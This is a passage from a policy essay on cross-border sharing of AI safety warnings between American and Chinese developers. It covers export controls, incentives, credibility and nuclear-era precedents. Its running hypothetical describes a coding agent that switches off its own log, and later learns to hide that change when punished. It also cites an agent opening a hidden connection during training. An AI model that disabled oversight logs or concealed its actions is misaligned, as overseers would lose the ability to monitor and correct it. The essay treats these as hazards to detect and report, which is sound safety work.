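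The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong applied this exemption to particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek would be exempt, while ERNIE 5.0 would not, because Baidu has kept it closed. The controls would therefore most restrict closed models, where outsiders depend most on the developer for a warning.

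For new weights, which are not public until the developer releases them, the ministry promises automatic licences. It says these should let an export go ahead almost as soon as the company declares it. They would also be available for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The ministry did not mention safety warnings among its examples, although its spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI. An explicit mention would have helped, because a developer with an urgent finding has no time to argue that a warning counts as joint research.

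The proposed controls exclude use of a model through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American tester could therefore keep questioning a closed Chinese model through its developer's servers, even if the developer needed a licence to explain how it had trained the model.

### The interim duty to register

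Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, until the final list takes effect. They must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and whenever the ministry specifically demands it. They have to state the recipient, country, purpose and price. Exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is covered, according to ministry guidance reprinted by the Securities Times (证券时报) in *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术*.

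A developer should not have to register a plain account of what a model did, because the account doesn't transfer ownership or license anything. The requirement is less clear for an unpublished fix. If Company B explained a restricted training method to Company A and allowed it to use the method, an official could call that a licence for use abroad, even if Company B charged nothing. The government would also learn from the registration exactly which American company had received the warning.

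The scheme may work more like an approval system, although the announcement mentions only registration. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote in October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If companies obtain rights by registering, officials can presumably withhold them. So far the registration requirement has not stopped large open releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily reported in November, but it is unknown whether Moonshot registered first.

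### The same findings in each direction

The table compares a Chinese developer writing to an American one with an American developer writing to a Chinese company that is not on the US Entity List.

| What the developer sends | From China | From the United States | Freer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper | Usually allowed, but not for most unrepaired flaws | Allowed if unclassified | From the US, slightly |
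| A private email about a model's misbehaviour | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | About equal |
| A private email about an unrepaired security flaw in the sender's own product | Generally forbidden | Usually allowed | From the US |
| Unpublished code for an ordinary safety test | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | About equal |
| Unpublished code for a hacking test | Banned or restricted under the draft | Sometimes needs a licence | From the US |
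| Detailed results of a biological or nuclear test | Often restricted, sometimes secret | Often needs a licence, sometimes secret | Neither |

Publishing a paper is the safest way to share a finding from either country. Chinese authors have to be more careful with security flaws, because China's 2021 rules limit when they may publish them and what tools they may attach. US export law does not stop an American researcher from posting an unrepaired flaw.

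American and Chinese developers are about equally free to describe misbehaviour to each other in *a private email*. If Company B in Hangzhou had been the first to notice its agent switching off the log, it could have told Company A in California what happened and on what kind of job. It would have had to think harder before adding the training method, especially if its model was closed and ranked in the world's top ten. Zhipu is freer to write to American companies than they are to write to it, because the Entity List restricts only what Americans may send it. When Zhipu writes to an American company, it faces the same Chinese rules as any other developer in China.

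Whether *test code* can legally be shared depends on what the test does. A program that checks whether a model answers honestly is unlikely to contain any of the 23 technologies. A test of whether a model can write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection might contain the technique whose export China proposes to ban, with no licence available. If a Chinese developer built a system like Claude Mythos, the draft would restrict the export of its method of finding flaws, and the 2021 rules would already limit who could be told about the flaws it found.

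*Hazardous-capability evaluations* face the most legal obstacles in both countries. China's export control law applies when a Chinese organisation gives a foreigner technical data about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The October draft would also ban exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes. Detailed results of a biological evaluation could fall under either, and a nuclear evaluation written with the help of weapons experts would probably be secret from the start. A Chinese developer could most likely still announce that its model had crossed a danger threshold, as an American one could, provided nobody had classified the result.

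## Would a warning from a rival be sent, and would it be believed?

In most cases, a developer could legally tell a competitor in the other country that a model had misbehaved. But the developer would have to want to help a rival, and the rival would have to believe a company that could profit from misleading it.

### When it pays to warn a competitor

A purely self-interested developer should send a warning when

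(fall in the chance of the rival's accident) × (harm the accident would do the sender) > (help given to the rival) + (secrets exposed)

where the last two terms are what the help and the secrets cost the sender.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning from Company A, the Californian developer whose coding agent switches off its log, would cut the chance of a serious accident at Company B in Hangzhou from 4 to 2 per cent. If the accident would cost Company A $500 million, the warning is worth $10 million to it. Sending the warning would cost Company A $7 million, made up of $3 million from helping Company B and $4 million from exposing secrets, so it should send it. But if there is only an even chance that Company B will believe the warning and act on it, the warning is worth only $5 million and Company A should keep quiet.

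The United States as a whole might lose far more from the accident than Company A would. If the country would lose $5 billion, even the doubtful warning is worth $50 million to it. Company A would bear the cost of sending the warning but receive only a small part of the benefit, so it may not send one even when its government would want it to. However, the government may also consider helping China more harmful than Company A does.

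How much an accident would harm the sender of a warning depends on the type of accident. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) separates problems that each country can handle alone, such as biased algorithms and privacy breaches, from dangers that cross borders, such as a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon. He argues that a major failure in either country would also bring a global backlash, sweeping restrictions and duplicate testing requirements that slow both countries' developers. The sender may benefit from a rival's lesser accidents. If a Chinese model leaked its customers' files, some of those customers might move to an American one.

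The case for warning a rival is strongest for the worst hazards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of an AI far more capable than people, so every state has a reason to share methods of keeping control. They also expect a race to encourage secrecy. An official who thinks coming second would be as bad as an accident will see helping the rival as a very serious harm, and so will judge almost no warning worth sending.

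### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

Bucknall and colleagues examined the costs on the right-hand side of the condition. They rated four areas of safety research against four risks of working with a rival:

| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
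| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the safest areas for cooperation, though they did not advise rivals to avoid the other two, infrastructure and evaluations. The ratings are expert judgements, and none is higher than moderate. *Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. *Protocols* are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. *Infrastructure* covers shared software and computers, and *evaluations* are methods of testing models.

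Protocols score well because most of their content is already common knowledge. Verification tools can be limited to checking facts that both parties have agreed to reveal, although a dishonest partner might build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

Most warnings would contain a test result, so they are closest to evaluations. Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and their techniques can be useful elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build this into their products. A rival that received a test for a dangerous ability could also use the scores to measure its progress towards that ability. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

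The two safest areas, protocols and verification, could still make warnings easier. A protocol can specify in advance what a developer should report and to whom, and verification could help the receiver check a report.

### Seatbelts and brakes

Even a harmless safeguard may encourage a rival to take more risks. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". People are more willing to give important work to an AI system they can control. RAND fears that China would become a stronger competitor, that its armed forces might adopt somewhat safer but still unreliable systems, and that a catastrophic accident might spread beyond its borders. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan permissive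 action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

RAND adds that studies of how models work internally have occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips.

One reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this but answers that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind, so a technique that saved a Chinese developer one month might close a quarter of the gap.

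In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) gives a better reply by comparing the two effects. He argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If "25 per cent safer" means 25 per cent fewer accidents per task, the receiver would have to give the model a third more tasks *because of the safeguard* before total accidents returned to their old level. RAND's objection therefore depends on how much the lack of safeguards is holding Chinese developers back.

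Safety flaws do not seem to hold back commercial models much. DeepSeek released both R1 and the first version of V4 Pro with weak protections against jailbreaks. The objection to warning a rival is stronger for military systems, because commanders have more reason than a chatbot company to reject an unreliable system.

The argument is also stronger against sharing a fix than against sharing a warning. Telling Company B that its agent may be switching off the log would probably delay its release and teach it little about building a better agent. The training method that fixes the fault, however, might make the agent reliable enough for many new jobs. RAND itself favours exchanges on less technical subjects, including risk management and incident reporting, where it thinks the United States could learn from China.

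### How much should the receiver believe?

The engineer at Company B has to judge both the hazard and the sender. The following example is illustrative, and its figures are assumptions.

Before any message arrives, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her agent has the fault. An honest rival would warn her in 90 per cent of cases where the fault is real and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of cases where it isn't. A manipulative rival, which wants to delay her release, would warn her 90 per cent of the time whether or not the fault is real. She thinks her rival is equally likely to be honest or manipulative.

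Imagine 2,000 such situations, half with each type of rival. The fault is real in 100 cases in each half.

- Honest rivals send 90 correct warnings and 45 false ones.
- Manipulative rivals send 90 correct warnings and 810 false ones.

Of the 1,035 warnings, 180 are correct. A warning therefore raises her belief from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. She should also become more suspicious of the sender, because 87 per cent of the warnings come from manipulative rivals.

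She then runs a test on her own agent that detects a real fault 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. It would flag 162 of the 180 real faults and about 43 of the 855 false ones. Her belief that the fault is real rises to about 79 per cent if her agent fails the test and falls to about 2 per cent if it passes.

The result depends less on her opinion of the sender once she has run the test:

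| Chance that the sender is honest | Belief after the warning | Belief after the warning and a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% | 79% |
| 90% | 43% | 93% |
| 100% | 67% | 97% |

If her superiors would delay the release only for a fault that was more likely real than not, they would need to be at least 94 per cent sure of the sender's honesty to act on the warning alone. Few companies trust a foreign competitor that much. A failed test would persuade her superiors even if they knew the sender was a habitual liar.

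A warning can therefore be useful before anyone believes it. Retraining the agent might take a month, but a test might take a day, and a 17 per cent chance of a serious fault justifies a day of testing. The sender mainly has to tell the engineer what to test and how.

A test that confirms the warning also improves the sender's reputation. In the example, the chance that the sender is honest falls to 13 per cent when the warning arrives and rises to 41 per cent when the agent fails the test. A few accurate warnings about minor faults could therefore make a later, urgent warning more credible.

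All this assumes that the test is sound. A manipulative rival could supply a test that every model fails, so the engineer should read the code and first try it on a model she knows is free of the fault. She doesn't need access to Company A's model, because she is checking whether her own agent has the fault. A convincing warning about misbehaviour is therefore relatively easy to give. A warning about biological weapons is much harder to check, because the sender usually can't share the test questions.

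### Other ways to be believed

A sender can also gain credibility by accepting a loss that a liar would avoid. *Cheap talk* is a statement that its maker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of signalling between states to AI. One state knows whether it would use a decisive lead in AI to violate another's sovereignty, and the other state has to guess. In the model, what the first state gains by exploiting its lead depends partly on the signal it sent beforehand, so breaking its word can reduce that gain.

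Company A could do something similar by publicly admitting the fault in its own agent and delaying its launch to fix it. Few companies would do this just to mislead a competitor. If these steps cut a manipulative rival's rate of false warnings from 90 to 20 per cent, a warning would raise the engineer's belief to 44 per cent instead of 17, before she ran any test.

Sometimes the receiver needs to check a claim about the sender's model, such as a statement that it passed a dangerous-capability test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to authenticate reported test results even when countries deeply distrust each other. But it assumes global political will comparable to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nothing like that exists today.

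Conversation can help too. Sheehan argues that exchanges on safety don't require trust in the other side's intentions. People who discuss a risk in detail can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it. Such conversations are weaker evidence than a test, since an expert can understand a risk and still mislead others about it.

### The distillation accusations

The even chance of manipulation in the example is arbitrary, but each side has recent reasons to suspect the other. On 8 September 2026 the US government accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun of large-scale distillation from American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), an advisory from the American electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (the NSA, CISA and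 FBI), says the companies used intermediaries to get around American restrictions and extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". The advisory contains at least one inconsistency. It dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the American models it lists include GPT-5, which OpenAI released only in August 2025. This mistake does not disprove the accusation, but it gives a sceptical Chinese reader a reason to doubt the rest of the advisory.

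An American manager who believes what the agencies say will expect a Chinese competitor to exploit anything it receives. That expectation increases both downsides in the sharing condition. American developers already work together through the Frontier Model Forum to counter distillation, so the companies they might warn are also companies they are guarding against.

The advisory gives Chinese developers a new reason for distrust as well. It recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied material less useful. A Chinese engineer who questions Claude to check an American finding can't be sure she is getting the same answers as other users. If her company has trained a model on the outputs of American models, she may even wonder whether the American company warning her about a fault helped cause it. No American company is known to have planted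 a dangerous fault in this way.

The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that is true, K3 might have picked up some of Fable's faults, and warnings about them would be especially valuable to Moonshot. But Moonshot could hardly ask Anthropic for details without appearing to admit the distillation.

### Talk of winning and holding back

American executives have also given Chinese developers reason to suspect their motives. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The next month, in an essay calling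 for a slowdown to make AI safer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that China taking the lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world".

These statements are poor evidence that the three companies would invent a hazard. Abiri argues that companies talk about a race with China partly to avoid regulation at home, and much of this language is therefore meant for Washington. But an engineer in Hangzhou who is advised to postpone a release will remember that the head of one American developer openly favours slowing its rivals.

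Chinese officials have similar doubts about safety negotiations. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told them that China sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. The suspicion has some basis, because Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably "place some constraints on China's development of AI". But he also proposed modest limits on American capabilities, and Brookings argued against treating the talks as arms control.

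Americans may suspect the reverse, that China will offer progress on safety to get more chips. Sheehan says the United States should walk away from talks if that is all Chinese officials want. Such suspicions are hard to settle because, as AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out, the same event often affects both the competition and the public good. A warning that delays a Chinese release by a month may prevent an accident and help an American competitor, whatever the sender intended.

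### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has sent sensitive warnings to Chinese companies for years. Through its Active Protections Program, it tells security firms around the world about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that the firms can prepare defences for their customers.

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified the members of its early warning programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempted attacks on 7 July. Some experts concluded that a member had probably misused the information. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, since attackers can find flaws on their own. Beijing denied involvement in the attacks.

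Microsoft investigated and cut back its early notices that same month. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply to members in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, which would include China. According to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025), these members now get general written descriptions instead of *proof-of-concept code*, which demonstrates how an attack works. Under Microsoft's current rules, the descriptions arrive six hours before the repairs. Members without that duty can get 24 hours' notice, or five days once they have a good record.

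A six-hour head start is a sensible compromise for Microsoft because it limits the damage from a leak. Even a firm with a spotless record can't promise to keep a secret that its government may demand. The firms also have little reason to doubt a notice about Microsoft's own product when the repair will appear the same day.

The compromise would work badly for AI developers. The engineer at Company B would need the demonstration code to reproduce the fault, and without it her belief might stay at 17 per cent. Six hours would also be far too little time for her to retrain a model before its weights became public.

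## What did Cold War exchanges on nuclear weapons safety achieve?

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a simple lock for nuclear weapons. After the Cold War it worked with Russia on much more complicated safeguards, but it refused to help China or Pakistan with locks. American and Chinese laboratories did improve the protection of nuclear material in China, mostly at civilian sites. The record suggests that a country can share the idea of a safeguard with a rival quickly, but that helping the rival build one usually takes years of contact between engineers.

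### Locks and sensors

The United States wanted permissive action links (PALs), coded locks against unauthorised use, because it kept nuclear weapons at its allies' bases in Europe. At a German airfield around 1960, American inspectors found a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission. One of the inspectors, the physicist Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead. In May 1962 President Kennedy received a memorandum with options for fitting PALs to the weapons in Europe. It is available in President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

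The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were mechanical locks with three-digit combinations. Later models used longer electronic codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon so a thief could not wire around it. It is therefore hard to explain how an advanced PAL works without also explaining how the weapon works.

An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead from arming until it has been through the conditions of its intended flight. A missile warhead accelerates hard, falls freely and then slows down as it re-enters the atmosphere. A warhead that is stolen or caught in a truck fire goes through none of these stages.

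The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how modern American weapons use this principle. A barrier shields the parts that set off the explosion from stray electricity, and two independent switches control the path through it. One switch responds only to a signal that a person must enter, and the other only to a signal confirming the expected flight path. Other essential parts fail early in a fire or crash, so the weapon stops working before the barrier fails. The chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident must be no more than one in a million.

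Inventing a safeguard did not guarantee its use, even in the country that invented it. The American armed forces resisted permissive action links (PALs) for years. In 1974, when two NATO members were close to war with each other, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller American weapons in the region still had no PALs, and fitting them took two more years.

### Four American decisions

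Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares four cases in which the United States had to decide whether to share nuclear safeguards with a country it did not fully trust.

| Country | Period | Safeguard | Earlier contact between weapons engineers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Early PALs | Almost none | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Advanced PALs | Limited | Withheld |
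| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safeguards | Extensive | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Advanced PALs | Almost none | Withheld |

The Soviet Union learned of PALs in several ways. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also discussed them at a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear war, and officials briefed the Soviets directly. The Americans could explain the idea without sharing blueprints. The economist Thomas Schelling later said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. The Soviet Union eventually had locks of its own, but it is hard to tell how much the American information contributed to them.

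In the early 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists asked Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for American help with older types of permissive action link (PAL), but they did not get it. American officials were also unsure how to explain the current types without revealing too much about the weapons that contained them.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. The United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld advanced PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

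Russia received the most help. Under an agreement signed in December 1994, American engineers helped Russian engineers build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of warheads across several sites. Because the system was connected to the warheads, a careless explanation could have exposed secrets on either side. The Americans often avoided this by telling the Russians which approaches would not work, without saying what the United States had done instead. Participants later said this was possible because they knew each other well from earlier projects.

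The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a device that measured the radiation from a closed container and showed only a yes or a no. It could confirm, for example, that the container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing the plutonium's exact composition, which Russian law protected. Engineers demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000, but no inspector ever used it to verify an agreement.

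Ding explains the four outcomes by the complexity of the safeguard. If it is simple, a government only has to be willing to share it. Sharing a complex safeguard also requires passing on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and rarely write down. Engineers from both sides have to work together to do this, and each side risks exposing sensitive information. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) therefore identifies complexity and mutual trust as the two main factors in Ding's account.

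Some details from the Chinese case support this. Clyde Layne, the chief scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, said that Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different technique. A written description would have been of limited use to people who did not yet know which device the Americans meant. Layne's colleague Nancy Prindle said that the Chinese participants in exchanges in 1997 and 1998 were all either over 60 or under 30, because the Cultural Revolution had deprived China of much of the generation between.

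### Was complexity the real obstacle?

Agnew, by then a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). This reading is doubtful, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty recognizes China as an existing one because it tested a bomb before 1967. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

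The treaty was a better reason to refuse Pakistan, which it does not recognise as a nuclear power. But it cannot explain why Russia received help and China did not, since it recognises both. The American and Russian governments wanted to cooperate and negotiated an agreement that let them do so.

The Chinese requests are also hard to reconcile with Ding's theory. If complexity had been the only obstacle, the United States could have helped with the older locks, whose principle it had explained to Moscow decades earlier. Ding could reply that the principle was public by 1982, so the Chinese must have wanted practical help, which is harder to give safely. This reply is plausible for a lock buried inside a weapon, but less so for a simple combination lock.

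Political risk explains this refusal better. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, an official who helped China's weapons scientists could expect criticism in Congress. Hostility alone does not explain the refusal, since relations with Moscow were also unfriendly at the time of the December 1962 speech about a lock. But that speech was much easier to defend in public than a visit by American engineers to a Chinese weapons factory would have been.

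Fear of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, applies most clearly to Pakistan. Helping Pakistan so soon after its first nuclear tests could have looked like a reward for testing. The fear also applied indirectly to China, because officials in Washington suspected China of links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Russia had engineers whom the Americans knew, but it also had a friendly government, an urgent problem after the Soviet collapse and a weapons programme as advanced as the American one. Hecker notes that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only 45 or 46. The Americans could therefore work with the Russians as equals, but expected to teach the Chinese more than they learned from them. The participants' accounts are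 good evidence that long acquaintance helped engineers share complex safeguards without revealing secrets, but weaker evidence that it was why the governments agreed to the sharing.

### Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led its efforts to work with China. He knows the subject very well, but he is defending his own programme.

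Scientists at Los Alamos came to know their counterparts at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, through academic contacts that began in the late 1970s. In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, Hecker and his colleagues concluded from these contacts that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe and had apparently not built in two important protections. One is *one-point safety*, which means that a weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive around its core goes off at a single point. The other is *insensitive high explosive*, which is much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash.

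The Americans had found hazards in Chinese weapons, and the Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapons safety. Hecker recommended it, but the State Department limited the initial programme to preventing proliferation and securing nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised the work. The Americans never got permission for a joint project on weapons safety.

Within those limits, the programme began workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and nuclear companies how to combine guarding, measuring and record-keeping so that nobody could remove nuclear material unnoticed. They held the demonstration at a civilian institute, and the methods revealed nothing about how to build a warhead.

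American officials mainly feared espionage, and Chinese scientists also worried about what visitors might learn. An institute believed to run China's test site declined to join a project on detecting earth tremors because the data might have revealed the power of past Chinese tests.

This caution was justified. Agnew had brought rock samples home from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990, including Stillman, worked in intelligence analysis. Stillman went to China nine times during the 1990s and wrote a 506-page manuscript about its weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Blocks Book*. A court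 let the CIA keep 23 sections of the manuscript secret.

The Chinese scientists were friendly with their guests but did not tell them everything either. When Hecker visited their main laboratory in October 1994, he found his hosts candid even about the Tiananmen protests, but he did not know at the time that China carried out a nuclear test that same week.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it widened the inquiry to possible spying at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China knew details of several American warheads, including the advanced W88.

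The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. A passage reproduced by the Arms Control Association lists China's sources as espionage, unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American weapons laboratories. The passage thus lists officially approved exchanges alongside espionage.

An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in 1999. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably used it to develop weapons faster. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable for safety, and asked for a separate assessment of them.

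The programme ended despite the panel's support. China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, while Congress and American agencies discouraged the laboratories' scientists from renewing it. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, though Hecker regards his security violations as very serious.

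Both sides tried to restart the exchanges from late 2003. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Bush administration officials could agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The general would not drop his request, because the Cox Report had also humiliated China's weapons scientists by leading many Chinese people to believe that these national heroes had copied American work. No later administration met the general's conditions, and the exchanges between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

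### What later cooperation achieved

Civilian cooperation recovered more easily. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. China built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing under an agreement with the Obama administration, and it opened in 2016. These achievements are fairly easy to verify because they consist of buildings, equipment and the removal of radioactive material.

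Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as an unlikely problem that mostly concerned other countries, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them that China should do more about it. Many of these discussions took place through Stanford University, which was not restricted by the dispute over the weapons laboratories.

It is much less clear whether American contact made China's weapons safer. Hecker believes that methods spread from the civilian institute to the weapons sites and improved security at all of them. But he admits that after the Cox Report the Americans lost their direct connection and could not be sure how much the weapons sites had adopted.

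China improved some of its weapons' safety without American help. It said a test in July 1996 had demonstrated the use of insensitive high explosive, one of the protections the Los Alamos scientists had found missing. The same series of tests gave China smaller and lighter warheads. This partly supports RAND's worry that safety and capability advance together, but it also shows that refusing to cooperate did not prevent either.

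Hecker found evidence in Russian publications that Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories had worked together since 1992, mostly on weapons science and less on security or safety. In their 1994 paper, he and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal delayed China's locks by at most a few years and gave the United States no say in how they worked.

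### Ideas and designs in AI

Some AI safety findings, like the idea of a lock, can be useful without technical details. In the hypothetical case of the coding agent that switches off its log, Company A could tell Company B in two sentences to check for this and to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it. Company B's engineers could work out the rest. Alibaba's discovery that an agent had opened a hidden connection during training is similar. Another developer could watch its own network traffic without knowing how Alibaba had trained the agent.

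Other findings are more like the design of an advanced PAL. A method for retraining the agent may depend on Company A's data, rewards and software, and on small adjustments that nobody has written down. Anthropic's nuclear filter and detailed tests for biological dangers are even closer parallels, because sharing them could reveal knowledge about weapons.

The same hazard can produce both kinds of finding, and the Russian exchanges suggest something in between. An engineer at Company A could tell Company B that punishing the agent for switching off the log had only taught it to hide the change, without explaining what had worked. This would save Company B a failed experiment and reveal little about Company A's training. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of the information barrier would be a test that showed only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, although both companies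 would have to trust the test.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes several common objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, its development is fast and hard to predict, and experts disagree about its risks. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because the differences show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

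Sharing is easier for AI developers than Ding's theory would predict, because American and Chinese engineers already have in common much of the tacit knowledge that Chinese weapons scientists lacked. Nuclear weapons designers in the two countries worked in secret and had little common experience, whereas AI engineers in California and Hangzhou read many of the same papers and train similar models. They can also publish a complicated safeguard as working code. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the American honesty test MASK without years of meetings with its developers.

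Private ownership makes sharing harder. The Kennedy administration could decide by itself to tell Moscow about PALs, and it had no sales to lose by making the Soviet arsenal safer. An AI company has to consider lost sales, legal risk and its government's reaction. After the Cox Report, it also has reason to fear that a warning sent with official approval will come up years later in an investigation of leaked secrets. A precise record of what it sent would help it defend itself, though good records would not have protected the laboratories from the politics of 1999.

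An open-weight model also differs from a locked bomb because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguard with further training. AI developers have far less time, too. Twenty years passed between the first Chinese scientific visit to Los Alamos in 1978 and the joint demonstration in Beijing, while Company B plans to publish its weights in six weeks. Two engineers who first meet after the fault appears could share the warning in that time, but probably not a complicated repair.

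## Did the agreements to report nuclear accidents work?

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about dangerous nuclear accidents, but no public record shows either country sending an accident warning under that promise. Their routine notices, mostly about arms-control treaties, have worked much better and number in the tens of thousands. The Soviet Union did report one nuclear accident quickly, in October 1986, but for political reasons that had little to do with the 1971 agreement.

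### From the hotline to the 1971 agreement

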